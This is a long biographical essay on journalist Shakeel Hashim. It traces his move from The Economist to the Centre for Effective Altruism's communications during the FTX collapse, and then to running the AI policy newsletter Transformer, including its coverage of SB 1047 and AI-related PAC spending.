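# Shakeel Hashim's path from The Economist and the Centre for Effective Altruism to Transformer

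## Who is Shakeel Hashim, and how did a news editor come to work for effective altruism?

Shakeel Hashim is a journalist in London who founded and edits Transformer, a publication on the politics and policy of advanced artificial intelligence. He worked in business and technology news for several years, finally as a news editor at The Economist, and in September 2022 became head of communications at the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA). CEA runs conferences, supports local groups and hosts an online forum for effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good. The risks of AI are among its main causes. Two months after Hashim started, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been a major donor to EA projects. By 2024 Hashim was a journalist again, at a nonprofit that funds reporting on AI.

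### Before effective altruism

Hashim has an Oxford degree in philosophy, politics and economics and started out in popular and financial news. Chris Roush's *The Economist hires Hashim as a news editor* (2022), a notice on a website that follows job moves in business journalism, lists jobs as a digital journalist at News UK, the publisher of The Times and The Sun, and as an analyst covering business and economics at Finimize, a financial news company. It also mentions work in The Observer, The Mail on Sunday, The Sun and the celebrity magazine Heat. None of this is dated. The first firm date is February 2020, when Hashim joined Protocol, a new technology site from the publisher of Politico.

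At Protocol, Hashim produced newsletters from London and worked as a reporter, then became growth manager, which meant finding and keeping readers. In a Twitter post quoted by Talking Biz News, he said he had loved the year's reporting but had "very much missed staring at spreadsheets and launching products". He had therefore already left reporting once before he moved into communications.

According to Roush's notice of 28 January 2022, Hashim was to start at The Economist the following week. CEA hired him that September, so he spent about seven months at The Economist, compared with roughly two years at Protocol. Later biographies nonetheless put the Economist job first. On a fundraising page, the Tarbell Center (2025), the nonprofit that later employed him, gives his background as "news editor at The Economist" and leaves out both Protocol and CEA. The Economist was a prominent title to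 leave so soon. In the late 2010s it put its circulation at 1.5m, more than four-fifths of it outside Britain.

It is hard for outsiders to tell what Hashim did at The Economist. A news editor generally decides which events deserve a story, finds someone to write it and edits the copy by the deadline, and the article is published as someone else's work. The Economist makes attribution harder still because it prints almost everything without a byline. Hashim had written for the paper before joining its staff, and some of that work went into *Uncommon Knowledge*, one of its books. But the job notices and his own short biographies list outlets rather than articles, so they don't show what he covered at The Economist or whether it included AI or EA. Protocol did print bylines, so his articles there are a better starting point for judging his reporting before CEA.

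### An interest that came first

Hashim's account on the EA Forum, the movement's public discussion site, dates from February 2022, the month he settled in at The Economist. He was still a news editor there when Giving What We Can, an organisation that encourages people to give part of their income to effective charities, wrote *Shakeel Hashim*, the profile that mentions his Oxford degree. Neither the account nor the profile is strong evidence on its own that he was involved in the movement, because a journalist might open a forum account to follow a beat, and the profile mentions no pledge and does not explain why he appears on the site.

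The early comments are better evidence. In one, Hashim praised a post for its point that reaching people outside EA was "crucial to achieving much of what we want to achieve", and added that those people need not become effective altruists for the effort to be worthwhile. He was using "we" as a member of EA. In another, he asked how much money GiveWell, a charity evaluator, could hand out before further donations did no more good than GiveDirectly, which sends cash to people in poverty. He also defended a plain public appeal for as much money as donors could give, arguing that billionaires are "just as online as anyone else". The comments are undated, but they appear before the first ones in which Hashim answers on CEA's behalf, so he probably wrote them during his months at The Economist. Two of the three are about who hears a message and whether it will work on them, which CEA was about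 to hire someone to think about full time.

### CEA, Effective Ventures and FTX

The name of Hashim's employer, the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), has referred to both the project that runs the conferences and the forum and the British charity that legally housed it alongside many other projects. That charity is now called Effective Ventures Foundation (UK), and its American sister charity changed its name in the same way. On the forum, Hashim described "Effective Ventures" as an umbrella term for the two charities, which were legally separate but worked together. Their projects included CEA, Giving What We Can, the careers service 80,000 Hours and the Centre for the Governance of AI. Under this arrangement, known as fiscal sponsorship, the sponsor receives the donations, employs the staff and answers to the regulator, so a project doesn't have to set up its own charity.

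Forum members wondered how far the centre steered the projects. Hashim told one of them that the boards oversaw the projects and occasionally stepped in, but left strategy to each project's executive director. He gave the example of Asterisk, a magazine housed by the American charity. It had published a very critical review of *What We Owe the Future*, a book by William MacAskill, who sat on the British charity's board. Hashim was by then CEA's head of communications and had reasons to play down central control, but his example is a good one.

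These were sizeable organisations. According to Effective Ventures Foundation (UK)'s *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements* (2023), the charity took in about £55.7m in the year to June 2022 and £62m in the year after. Nearly 5,500 people attended CEA's main conferences in the second year, and about 5,200 went to its regional ones. The charity's *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements* (2024) put CEA's spending for that year at £12.4m. The grants listed in the 2024 accounts give an idea of the range of the movement's interests. In the year to June 2024, the charity gave £1m to the Malaria Consortium, £173,000 to the Alignment Research Center, which works on AI safety, and £68,000 to Crustacean Compassion.

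Most of the money came from individual donors and from Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving. The FTX Foundation, FTX's charitable arm, was another funder. The British charity's settlement with FTX's bankruptcy estate over the repayment of FTX funds cost £3.34m, or about 5% of that year's income. That is at best a rough guide to how much FTX's funding mattered, because it leaves out the American charity and a settlement need not equal everything a charity received. Besides damaging the movement's reputation, FTX's failure forced some projects that had planned on its money to change their plans or find other donors. Money already received was also at risk, since a bankrupt company's estate can try to recover past gifts.

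The trustees of the structure that employed Hashim decided in November 2023 to turn every project into an independent organisation, and they are now dismantling it. Effective Ventures Foundation (UK)'s *Trustees' Report* (2025) states that the charity expects to wind down in 2026 or later. Its income for the year to June 2025 was £12.1m, according to the Charity Commission's *Charity overview Effective Ventures Foundation*, about a fifth of its income two years earlier.

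### A job that nobody had held

CEA's head of communications was a new post in 2022. As Hashim understood it, people in several EA organisations wanted the movement to present itself well, but worried that each organisation was leaving this to the others because nobody was in charge of it. CEA hired him to take charge. Some months later, a forum member complained that CEA had neglected social media. Hashim agreed, and said nobody there had worked mainly on communications or marketing until he arrived in September.

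The charity's accounts support this. Effective Ventures Foundation (UK) listed more communications capacity among CEA's objectives for the year to June 2023, and reported that CEA had started a team to work on "promoting and protecting EA" beyond the community, through the press and social media. The accounts also show that another project, Forethought, promoted MacAskill's book and found media opportunities for public figures who could talk about EA. Forethought was separate from CEA and had its own director and purposes, which fits the complaint that nobody looked after communications as a whole.

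CEA probably wanted a communications chief because EA was growing and getting more publicity. *What We Owe the Future* came out in August 2022 with a press campaign behind it, and EA was reaching people who had never heard of it. The collapse of FTX was not the reason, since Hashim began in September and FTX collapsed in November.

The reasons CEA chose Hashim and he accepted have to be inferred, because Talking Biz News reported the move in a few lines and gave none. CEA was probably attracted by his knowledge of how newsrooms pick stories and his experience running audience growth at a start-up. His forum comments suggest that he already shared the movement's aims and thought its members talked too much among themselves. He had also left reporting once before and had taken up EA, at least as a forum member, soon after starting at The Economist, so his move from news editor to spokesman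 seems less abrupt than it looks on a CV.

### AI safety, Tarbell and Transformer

By June 2023, much of Hashim's work at CEA was on AI. He thought the subject urgently needed more people who could deal with the press, and he did this work without EA branding. To judge what worked, he asked people in Washington what had set off the new political interest in AI safety. They "overwhelmingly cited" the CAIS letter, he wrote in a forum comment around that time. The Center for AI Safety had published the letter, a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI, in May 2023 with the signatures of researchers and company heads. Hashim had heard that a Financial Times article by the investor Ian Hogarth may have had a similar effect in Britain. He called his method imperfect. Officials may not know what influenced them, but he was at least asking the people who made the decisions.

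His departure from CEA is harder to date. He still held the title in the summer of 2023, and the Tarbell Center lists him as a journalist in residence for 2024. A later forum biography by Hashim lists the residency first and CEA under "previously", but gives no date for the change. In its accounts for the year to June 2024, Effective Ventures Foundation (UK) credited CEA's communications side with only one achievement, taking part in a working group on the EA brand. The year before, CEA had a new communications team busy with press and social media. The difference would make sense if Hashim had left, or had moved entirely to AI, early in the year to June 2024, though other explanations are possible.

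It is also unclear which organisation Hashim did his AI safety work for once it outgrew CEA. It may have been the AI Safety Communications Centre, which offered communications support to the AI safety community and put journalists in touch with experts. Open Philanthropy recommended a $288,000 grant to Effective Ventures for the project. The centre's work was close to what Hashim thought the field lacked, and, like CEA, it was legally part of Effective Ventures. But the grant notice doesn't list any staff, so his involvement is a guess.

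Cillian Crosson founded the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism in 2022 after going through Charity Entrepreneurship, an incubator for new nonprofits. He named it after Ida Tarbell, the American reporter who investigated Standard Oil. Its largest programme teaches people early in their careers about AI and reporting, and places them for nine months in newsrooms such as The Guardian, Bloomberg and Time, with a stipend of up to $70,000. The center also gives grants for single reporting projects, usually between $1,000 and $15,000, and pays for residencies in which experienced journalists can study AI in depth. Hashim held one of these residencies in 2024, as did Nathaniel Popper, who came from The New York Times and went on to an editing job at Bloomberg.

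*Shakeel Hashim on AI Journalism*, an interview Daniel Filan published in January 2025, describes Hashim's second role at Tarbell, as grants director, in which he helped finance other people's coverage of AI while writing his own. Tarbell had just started the grants programme and was looking to fund work on the harms of AI, what goes on inside AI companies, and regulators that lack the money to regulate. Hashim told Filan that funding was the main obstacle to good AI journalism, because plenty of reporters were able and willing to do the work but newsrooms could not pay for their time.

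Hashim returned to journalism through Tarbell but stayed close to EA. The incubator run by Tarbell's founder received £103,000 from Effective Ventures Foundation (UK) in the year to June 2024. Filan described Tarbell as one of the AI organisations in the EA world when asking about its unusual name, and Hashim explained the name without disputing the description. His residency became a permanent job running Transformer, which had begun as a newsletter. His biography on Transformer's website also listed him on the leadership team of Tarbell, which published Transformer until a separation that became public in October 2026.

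## What did Hashim do at the Centre for Effective Altruism when FTX collapsed, and afterwards?

FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. The FTX Future Fund, a grant programme of the FTX Foundation, had reportedly awarded CEA $13.9m. Two trustees of the British charity that housed CEA also had roles in FTX's philanthropy. Nick Beckstead was chief executive of the FTX Foundation, and William MacAskill was an unpaid adviser to the Future Fund. The Charity Commission's *Charity Inquiry* (2024) found that their double roles made it unclear whom the two men were acting for at any given time, but found no evidence that either had acted against the charity's interests. The charity did not require new trustees to disclose possible conflicts until October 2022.

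The British and American charities eventually paid FTX's bankruptcy estate $26,786,503. The British charity paid £3.34m, less than a fifth of the total. *EV updates FTX settlement and the future of EV* (Robinson, 2023) says the total matched everything the two charities had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. Its author, Zach Robinson, became the American charity's chief executive after the collapse and later ran CEA.

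The day after the bankruptcy, the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) published *Statement on recent events* (2022), three short paragraphs signed by its executive director, Max Dalton. The statement said that if Bankman-Fried and other executives had lied to customers or defrauded them, they had not acted in accordance with the principles of effective altruism. It also expressed sympathy for FTX's customers. It did not mention the subjects CEA knew most about, its own FTX money and the two trustees.

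### The argument over silence

On 15 November, Hashim told the EA Forum to expect far less communication from EA organisations in the short term than its members would want. He said legal proceedings would probably take a long time, and lawyers would scrutinise anything said by anyone even loosely connected with FTX. The organisations were still working out what had happened, and he didn't want to share information that might prove wrong. Everyone who might have answered questions was also overwhelmed with work. He wanted to speak freely, but he also wanted to keep people from saying things they would regret for years. He called these hard trade-offs and doubted that he and his colleagues would always get them right.

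Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, a forum with many of the same readers, made the main objection. He thought guarded public relations had helped cause the crisis, and that EA organisations were repeating the mistake by working out a story in private to present later as fact. He also thought "legal risk" mostly meant risk to the organisations and their leaders, not to the movement. If EA had played a part in one of the century's biggest frauds, he thought learning from it was worth a few hundred hours of legal trouble. He thought official statements should take weeks, but he wanted the people who knew most to join the discussion as individuals and share what they knew, partly because many people's plans depended on FTX money.

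Some of Habryka's best evidence came from his own experience. He had heard damaging rumours about Bankman-Fried well before the collapse and passed them on to his team in confidence, but the warning did not spread beyond them. He admitted he had not foreseen fraud on anything like that scale.

An anonymous member replied that caution might be a healthy reaction to recklessness, and that few people apart from grant recipients needed answers within days. Habryka accepted the tension, but said people could be reckless in what they did and very careful about their reputations, as Bankman-Fried had been. Others were more critical of Hashim. One said that court cases take years, and that someone too busy to speak has decided that something else matters more.

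Another member asked whom Hashim represented. Effective Ventures employed him, and he had said he was working on its response. But his colleague Julia Wise told the forum in *Media attention on EA (again)* (2022) that he handled communications for "all of EA, not CEA in particular". A commenter asked what would ensure this if EA's interests and CEA's diverged, for instance over what board members had known about Bankman-Fried's conduct in 2018. It was a good question, because Hashim was responsible for the whole movement's reputation but worked for the part of it with the most to fear from a lawsuit.

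Tyler Whitmer, a lawyer who had worked on litigation arising from Enron and Lehman Brothers, defended the leaders' silence, even though he had just lost a promised Future Fund grant and had some reason to want answers. He inferred from their silence only that they had good lawyers. Even a blameless witness, he wrote, can face large bills and hours of hostile questioning. People also confuse what they knew at the time with what they later read in the press, and a skilled lawyer can make an innocent mistake look like a lie. He added that speaking carelessly could draw in colleagues who had done nothing wrong and waste the time of professionals whose fees come out of the money left for FTX's creditors.

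Habryka complained that this gave no idea of the size of the risk, so he estimated it. He assumed that a leader who spoke out had a 10% chance of being drawn into proceedings, which would take $10,000 and 25 hours. That made the expected loss $1,000 and two and a half hours. Whitmer thought this was a minimum, and only for a witness who faced no liability. Another commenter put the extra exposure to lawsuits at roughly $250,000 for a medium-sized or large organisation that spoke out. The two estimates are compatible, since the first is for an individual and the second for an institution, but Hashim was speaking for an institution.

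Later events mostly support what Hashim said about the legal danger. The Charity Commission opened a statutory inquiry in December 2022, and the charities had to negotiate with the bankruptcy estate over every dollar they had received that year. Information really was scarce, too. Robinson recalls in *Reflections and lessons from Effective Ventures* (2024) that even working out how much FTX money the charities held took time, because it depended on which entities counted as FTX and on what the projects had already spent. Some projects had spent money that FTX had promised but never sent.

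Habryka was closer to the truth about how long the silence would last and how much harm it would do. MacAskill drafted a forum post shortly after the collapse, and his advisers told him things would be clearer by January. By March 2023 he had another post ready, but Mintz, the law firm investigating Effective Ventures' relationship with FTX, objected that it could influence other witnesses. He recorded interviews about FTX in March 2024, sixteen months after Hashim had asked for patience in the short term. MacAskill wrote afterwards that he still felt clueless about how he should have handled communication. Robinson believes the restrictions seriously worsened the community's understanding of events and contributed to a loss of trust in its leaders. When he and his colleagues pressed their outside lawyers, they often found the advice too broad. Yet he remains "very unsure" whether the strict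 policy was a mistake, because it may have prevented lawsuits. Nobody can check whether it did, and Robinson helped run the organisation he is assessing.

It is harder to tell whether guarded public relations helped cause the crisis. Mintz found no evidence that anyone at Effective Ventures knew about the fraud. But Habryka complained that people had kept quiet about their doubts over Bankman-Fried's honesty, and someone could have those doubts without knowing of any crime. More openness before 2022 might have made EA less dependent on FTX, but it probably would not have exposed the fraud.

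Hashim's part in setting the policy is unclear. Robinson says two boards shared the decision, with advice from lawyers and later involvement from two chief executives. According to Robinson, staff and board members needed central approval for any public communication about FTX in November and December 2022. Hashim's post explained why people might prefer to keep quiet, but it didn't say that many of them needed permission to speak. If the rule was already in force on 15 November, he left out something his readers would have wanted to know. Robinson thinks Effective Ventures should have been clearer in public about the policy.

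### Wytham Abbey

Under the same post, a forum member asked about Wytham Abbey, a country house near Oxford that had reportedly been on the market for £15m. The member asked what CEA had bought, who used it, who had approved the purchase and why, and where the money came from. Another commenter noted that CEA could answer all this without new research or new legal risk.

Hashim answered, and by 6 December 2022 other members were quoting him. He said Effective Ventures had bought the abbey in April, along with less than 1% of the 2,500-acre estate that the questioner had mentioned. It was to become a centre for workshops, modelled on specialist venues such as Oberwolfach, the mathematics institute in Germany. He said the money came from a large grant made for the purpose, and none of it from FTX or people connected with it. This dealt with the most urgent worry, that FTX's bankruptcy estate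 might be able to claim the house. He did not name the donor or the people who had approved the purchase, or explain why a house like this was a good use of charitable money.

Hashim's reply didn't settle the matter. By the time he had to explain the purchase, people were already asking what else CEA hadn't told them. *Why did CEA buy Wytham Abbey*, a forum post of 6 December, quoted his reply and said that an already shaky trust in CEA had suffered further. The New Yorker had mentioned the purchase in August, but many members seem to have missed it. *Reflections on Wytham Abbey*, another forum post, argues that an open announcement at the start would have saved the charity a lot of trouble. That seems right, though the decisions it criticises were made before Hashim arrived. Owen Cotton-Barratt, the trustee who had raised the money, said the project's backers had wanted to avoid hype and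 to announce it once the centre was ready.

### Two apologies in January 2023

In January 2023 Nick Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher whose work on existential risk had influenced effective altruism (EA), apologised for a 1990s email in which he had used a racial slur. On 12 January Hashim posted the *CEA statement on Nick Bostrom's email* (2023). It said that EA rests on the core belief that "all people count equally", and it condemned Bostrom's "recklessly flawed and reprehensible words". It was one paragraph long and linked to neither the email nor the apology.

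Habryka objected to nearly all of it. He denied that equal worth was a founding belief of EA. He thought EAs give people roughly equal weight because the facts suggest that people differ little in the relevant ways, and that EAs could in principle change their minds about this. He doubted that the statement spoke for CEA's own staff, and thought individuals should say what they believed under their own names. He also couldn't tell whether CEA was condemning the old email or the new apology, and suspected it of being vague on purpose. Amber Dawn, another member, defended the opening sentence. She took it to mean that one person's wellbeing matters no more than another's, which is compatible with helping some people first because they have more to gain. The two comments finished with similar scores, 177 and 187, so the forum was divided, at least on the philosophy.

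Hashim replied eight days later. CEA had drafted the statement as a short quote for journalists who asked for comment, and he now thought posting it to the community had been a mistake. He had been referring to the email, and it had not occurred to him that anyone might read the statement differently. He called the first sentence "sloppy", and CEA edited its introductory essay to present its principles as "core hypotheses, but subject to revision". He was still glad to have said something, because he thought members needed to hear that CEA cared about inclusion.

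The explanation is plausible, because a press quote has to be brief and make sense out of context, which leaves little room for links or qualifications. Forum readers expect the reasoning, and when it is missing, some assume that someone is hiding it. Hashim added that he shared the concern that CEA and others cared too much about public relations, and that he thought "truthfully saying what you believe — carefully and with compassion" was almost always more important than anything else. One forum member pointed out that CEA's media policy stopped employees from commenting on controversial issues without permission from leaders, including Hashim, and asked whether he now disagreed with the policy.

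The question was more pressing because Hashim had just used that freedom himself. On 13 January Expo, a Swedish magazine that monitors the far right, reported on a proposed grant from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI and nuclear risk that later funded Tarbell. *FLI alleged to have offered funding to far right foundation* (2023) recounts that the institute had signed a letter of intent to give $100,000 to a foundation linked to Nya Dagbladet, a far-right online newspaper. Speaking for himself, not CEA, Hashim called the report "absolutely horrifying" if true. He wrote that anyone who had knowingly agreed to fund a neo-Nazi group should have no place in the community, and that he couldn't understand why the institute had not explained itself.

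He posted this six hours after Expo published its article and less than two and a half hours after the first mention on the forum. A commenter who worked out these times in the discussion of the *FLI FAQ on the rejected grant proposal controversy* called the demand for such a fast reply absurd. The demand was also awkward because Hashim had asked for patience over FTX. When a member raised this, he answered that FTX involved bankruptcy, possible claims on past grants and apparent crimes, while the institute seemed to face no such complications. He added that CEA had at least made its view of Bankman-Fried clear very quickly.

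The distinction is fair, but legal risk was only one of the reasons he had given in November. The others were missing information and overstretched people, and the institute had both problems. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on a controversial rejected grant proposal* (2023), published on 18 January, explained that the mother of its president, Max Tegmark, had died in December, its treasurer was on maternity leave and its secretary had been travelling. The institute had rejected the proposal in November, a month before Expo first contacted it, and had paid nothing.

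Hashim apologised for his haste and said he should have shown more empathy. He denied having attacked the institute for the sake of appearances. The report, coming straight after the Bostrom affair, had upset him, and he had wanted to show other non-white people in particular that EA wasn't racist. But he still found it worrying that the proposal had got so far before anyone flagged it, and he thought the institute should have told Expo more. The institute admits in its own account that its initial vetting was insufficient, which supports his first point. His second point is also stronger than his original complaint, because Expo had been asking questions since 15 December.

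Members disagreed about what he had done wrong. One argued that wanting to show that EA isn't racist is itself a public relations motive, however sincere, and that CEA's communications should aim at accurate beliefs even when these make EA look bad. Another said a head of communications should have contacted the institute first, because his job title gave weight to anything he posted. Rob Bensinger, who did similar work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety group, disagreed. He wanted professional EAs to speak for themselves more often, and thought the problem was that Hashim's comments served the search for truth poorly. Bensinger's view fits better with what Hashim had just said about candour. A rule against public criticism would have prevented the mistake, but it would also have brought back the guardedness members had complained about since November.

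### The strategy of June 2023

In January Hashim had promised to write about his general approach to communications. Five months later, in *How CEA’s communications team is thinking about EA communications at the moment*, Hashim (2023) described a team of two people with outside advisers. He said the team aimed to give the outside world an "accurate, and positive" impression of EA, and to help EA organisations use publicity for particular ends, such as promoting a report on charitable giving or making the case for AI safety.

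He was wary of the press. Hostile coverage had died down, but he expected some to return in the autumn with Bankman-Fried's trial and several new books. A campaign like the one in the summer of 2022 could remind people of FTX just before that happened. CEA was also looking for a new executive director, who might change its direction or even its name. So the team would mostly use EA's own channels to present EA as something like a university, a place for "intellectual exploration, incredible research, and real-world impact". The team planned to promote work such as research on how to weigh the interests of different animals, and a charity that tackles lead poisoning. He thought the EA brand was "neutral-to-harmful" for AI safety and wanted a coalition without it.

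The objections were mild compared with January's. Brad West thought the plan too cerebral, and Hashim agreed that it had to show action as well as ideas. A member called Larks proposed a rule of "no first strikes", under which EA would never personally attack someone who had not attacked it first. Another member replied that EA's real problem was that it never hit back. Even after the apology in January, Hashim would not accept the rule if it ruled out criticising institutions or the powerful. He said it could be right to go first against an AI company that was recklessly advancing its technology, or a virology laboratory with lax safety standards.

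The first goal raises a harder problem, because an accurate impression of EA may not be positive. The strategy doesn't specify which takes priority, although Hashim's remarks in January suggest that he would have chosen accuracy. *My disagreements with CEA’s approach to stewarding EA* (2026), a post by a former CEA employee, discusses the same problem. It is about CEA's later strategy, not Hashim's, but much of it applies to both. It argues that FTX happened within EA as well as to it, since many EA leaders had supported and celebrated Bankman-Fried. People lost trust in the movement, and their distrust was at least partly justified. Better messaging can help when outsiders misunderstand EA, but whether EA deserves more trust depends on its governance, transparency and accountability.

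Hashim's own evidence partly supports this. He cited polling that found no fall in public sentiment towards EA after FTX collapsed, and suspected that any damage was among people who had heard of both, including journalists and politicians. These were the people best placed to ask what EA's leaders had known, and profiles of innovative charities would not have answered them. Much of the work that might have done so was outside his job. Effective Ventures replaced both boards, appointed chief executives and began checking the background of anyone likely to give more than $50,000, changes that Hashim could publicise but not make.

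## How does Transformer cover AI, and what does that owe to Hashim's earlier jobs?

Transformer began as a private weekly email in which Hashim summarized AI news. For about a year he sent it to hundreds of people who worked in the field, including powerful figures in government, universities and nonprofits. He then opened it to everyone, and in the launch post he promised occasional reporting and opinion as well.

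Transformer probably launched between late April and early July 2024. Hashim published four articles with the launch post. One of them, *Meet Meta's AI lobbying army*, uses American lobbying reports for the first quarter of 2024, which were due in late April. In September 2024, Transformer's archive listed articles back to 10 July but did not include the launch post or the four articles. So when Hashim said in September 2025 that he had launched Transformer "a year ago", he was rounding.

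Other people wrote for Transformer from early on. Lynette Bye contributed an article in July 2024 on the promises AI companies had made to the White House. But Hashim alone signed the weekly issues in Transformer's archive from October 2024 to mid-January 2025. In September 2025, a "(mostly) one-person, once-a-week newsletter" became a newsroom, in what Hashim called "Transformer 2.0". The announcement introduced Jasper Jackson, from the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, as managing editor, and Celia Ford, a neuroscientist who had written for Vox and Wired, as a reporter in the San Francisco Bay Area. Jamie Condliffe took charge of a new section for outside opinion. Veronica Irwin joined in February 2026 to report on policy. By April, according to a Transformer job advertisement, it had a newsroom of four and more than 11,000 subscribers, and aimed for 20,000 by the end of the year.

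### Why start another AI publication?

One reason Hashim gave in his interview with Filan was the shortage of money that Tarbell's grants were meant to ease. AI reporters kept telling him they had far more to cover than they had time for, and he thought the subject was changing faster than newsrooms could build teams to follow it.

He also thought many journalists did not take transformative AI seriously. He said people in the industry widely believed that AI able to do nearly everything a human can do was possible and close, but reporters tended to hear this as marketing. He found their suspicion fair up to a point, since technologists have often promised to change the world and often been wrong. But he thought the belief was sincere and had good reasons behind it, and he wanted reporters at least to treat it as a hypothetical and ask what would happen to the economy, politics or the climate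 if such systems arrived in two years. Filan remarked that magazines ran sympathetic profiles of people who feared an AI catastrophe, while newspapers hardly ever asked which presidential candidate would handle one better. Hashim replied that journalists presented these people as having a strange and interesting belief.

Sincerity is weak evidence, because people can be sincerely wrong, but the case for exploring the hypothetical does not depend on it. Newspapers write about wars and pandemics that may never happen, and they could do the same here. His complaint also describes 2024 better than 2026. *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) recounts that by September 2026 the heads of the major AI companies were calling for slower development and President Trump was blaming a conspiracy against AI. The subject was therefore already part of political news, whether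 or not political reporters believed in it.

The last reason was that people who work on AI policy often have good arguments they have never written down. Hashim's example was compute thresholds, rules that apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. He thought many people had sound reasons for supporting them but had not seen those reasons explained simply and briefly, so he wrote an article that did so. This work is useful but close to advocacy, because he was choosing arguments he already found convincing.

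### Declared views and working rules

Transformer's *Editorial standards and ethics* (2025) states as a core view that there is a "non-negligible chance" that society is close to developing transformative AI, and a chance that it could bring large-scale risks. Transformer does not claim to know how likely this is or when it might happen, and calls deep uncertainty the only correct response to the current state of AI. It says the chances over the coming decades are high enough to take seriously, and covers AI on that basis.

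These core views commit Transformer to less than Hashim's own position at the launch, when he told readers he firmly believed that AI needed regulation and that the powerful people involved needed more scrutiny. The core views do not mention regulation, and staff are free to disagree with one another. Hashim himself still strongly favours regulation, and in September 2026 he called Trump's refusal to regulate "terrible policy".

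The working rules deal mostly with sources. Every conversation is on the record unless the source and the reporter agree otherwise beforehand. "On background" means Transformer can quote the source without naming them, under an agreed description such as "a former OpenAI employee". Transformer promises never to describe a press officer as "a source familiar", a phrase that suggests an insider talking independently. Reporters may not use anything said off the record unless they can get it elsewhere.

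Transformer does not let sources approve their quotes after an on-the-record interview or see a draft, though a reporter may go back to them to check facts. It is willing, however, to talk off the record first and discuss afterwards which passages the source would like to put on the record. If the reporter agrees to this at the start, a cautious company could get much of the control that quote approval would give it.

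Transformer promises to seek a response from any person or company it criticises before publishing, and to reflect their answer fairly. It clearly marks all corrections except those of typing errors, and repeats serious ones in the next newsletter. Staff use AI tools for research, drafting and editing, and the results go through the same fact-checking as other work.

### The campaign against SB 1047

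SB 1047 was a 2024 California bill to reduce the risk of catastrophes caused by AI. It applied to models that cost more than $100m to train. The AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported it, Fortune (2024) reported, while critics included Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, and the Stanford professor Fei-Fei Li. The loudest opponent was Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm. Hashim and Garrison Lovely, a freelance journalist with his own newsletter, compared the firm's claims with the bill in *Lies and deception* (2024).

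Andreessen Horowitz had said that developers would have to prove their models "can't possibly be used" for the hazards the bill defined. The bill at the time required "reasonable assurance", which it specified did not mean full or practical certainty. Legislators later lowered the standard to "reasonable care". The firm had also warned of criminal liability, which Hashim and Lovely found would apply only to people who intentionally lied to the government. The startup incubator Y Combinator organised a letter saying that developers could go to jail for failing to foresee misuse. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* reaches the same conclusion as Hashim and Lovely about criminal liability, because perjury in California requires a person to state something they know to be false.

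In an article for Fortune, Li said the bill's "kill switch" would devastate people who build on open-source AI models, which anyone can download and change. Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, replied that the bill had never required developers to be able to shut down modified copies outside their control, and an amendment made this explicit. Hashim and Lovely added that Li had not disclosed that Andreessen Horowitz was an investor in her AI company. They also reported that Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, cited Li and a letter from members of Congress when she came out against the bill, and that OpenAI then cited Pelosi and those members. *Things I learned making the SB 1047 documentary*, a later post on the EA Forum, traces the claims along a similar route from Andreessen Horowitz through Li and Congress to Pelosi.

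The report is strongest where it compares claims with the bill's text. It is weaker on motive, because repeating a false statement after a correction suggests dishonesty but doesn't prove it, which is not enough to support the accusation of lying in its title. Some of the rebuttals also come from the bill's supporters. Hashim and Lovely cited the involvement of Dan Hendrycks, an AI researcher, as evidence that experts had helped write the bill, but didn't mention that he ran a nonprofit that campaigned on AI safety. They noted that Andreessen Horowitz had not responded to a request for comment, but didn't say whether they had approached Li.

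They did acknowledge a reasonable case against the bill and named two critics who had argued it in good faith, but they did not try to answer it. Andreessen Horowitz (2024), in a letter to Senator Scott Wiener, predicted that the bill would hold back innovation and investment and weaken America's technological lead. A close reading of the bill cannot refute those forecasts. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024 and set up a working group on AI policy instead. Li was one of the group's leaders, according to Wiener's office.

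### The issue of 16 October 2026

Transformer's weekly digest separates news from argument. A recent issue, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026), opens with three one-sentence news items under the heading "Need to know". One reports that eight state attorneys general had sued OpenAI over claims that ChatGPT harms minors. The next section, "The big story", is a first-person argument signed by Hashim. It is followed by links to Transformer's other articles and quotations from public figures. The rest of the digest consists of short entries on subjects such as policy. A typical entry, from Transformer's *Can Alexandr Wang save Meta?* in June 2025, reports in two short sentences that Google had appointed a new chief AI architect and that Meta had reportedly tried to poach him.

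Transformer separated news and opinion less strictly at first. The summary of its 6 September 2024 issue listed "Ilya Sutskever's hypocrisy", a judgement on a co-founder of OpenAI, between two news items.

The big story in October was about Leading the Future, a super PAC (an American political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates). It started in 2025 with more than $100m from Andreessen Horowitz, the investor Ron Conway and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, to oppose AI regulation. Hashim argued that it was failing. His main evidence was Federal Election Commission filings showing no new donations in the latest quarter, $28.4m spent and more than $20m in hand. He also cited reports in other outlets that Conway regretted his donation and that Brockman had withdrawn one of $25m after protests from OpenAI staff. Hashim told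 readers that Transformer's own reporting had reportedly helped cause those protests.

The filings support the claim that the money had dried up. His claim that a safety coalition was willing to outspend the PAC needs qualifying. He lists about $8m in spending by three groups that favour AI safety, which is more than the roughly $4.65m Leading the Future had disclosed for the past month but much less than its total.

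He also wrote that no amount of PAC money could overcome the public's wish for regulation. Yet Leading the Future had spent $8.2m against the congressional candidate Alex Bores, who lost. Hashim reported this himself and pointed out that the winner also supported strong regulation. The polls behind his view of the public had appeared in the issue of 18 September. They found that 60% of the electorate wanted AI development slowed even if China got ahead, but according to the same article, AI ranked only 22nd among the issues voters cared about. Hashim usually reports evidence that counts against him, so readers can see where his conclusions go further than the figures. The October article does not mention asking Leading the Future for comment, although the rules require this before criticism of a company.

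Hashim has favoured public records from the start. For the launch article on Meta, he counted 30 lobbyists working on AI and warned that companies need not report how much they spend on each issue. That July, for *Meta-funded group floods Facebook with anti-AI regulation ads*, he used Meta's advertising database to estimate that the group had spent between $150,000 and $190,000.

### What came from which job

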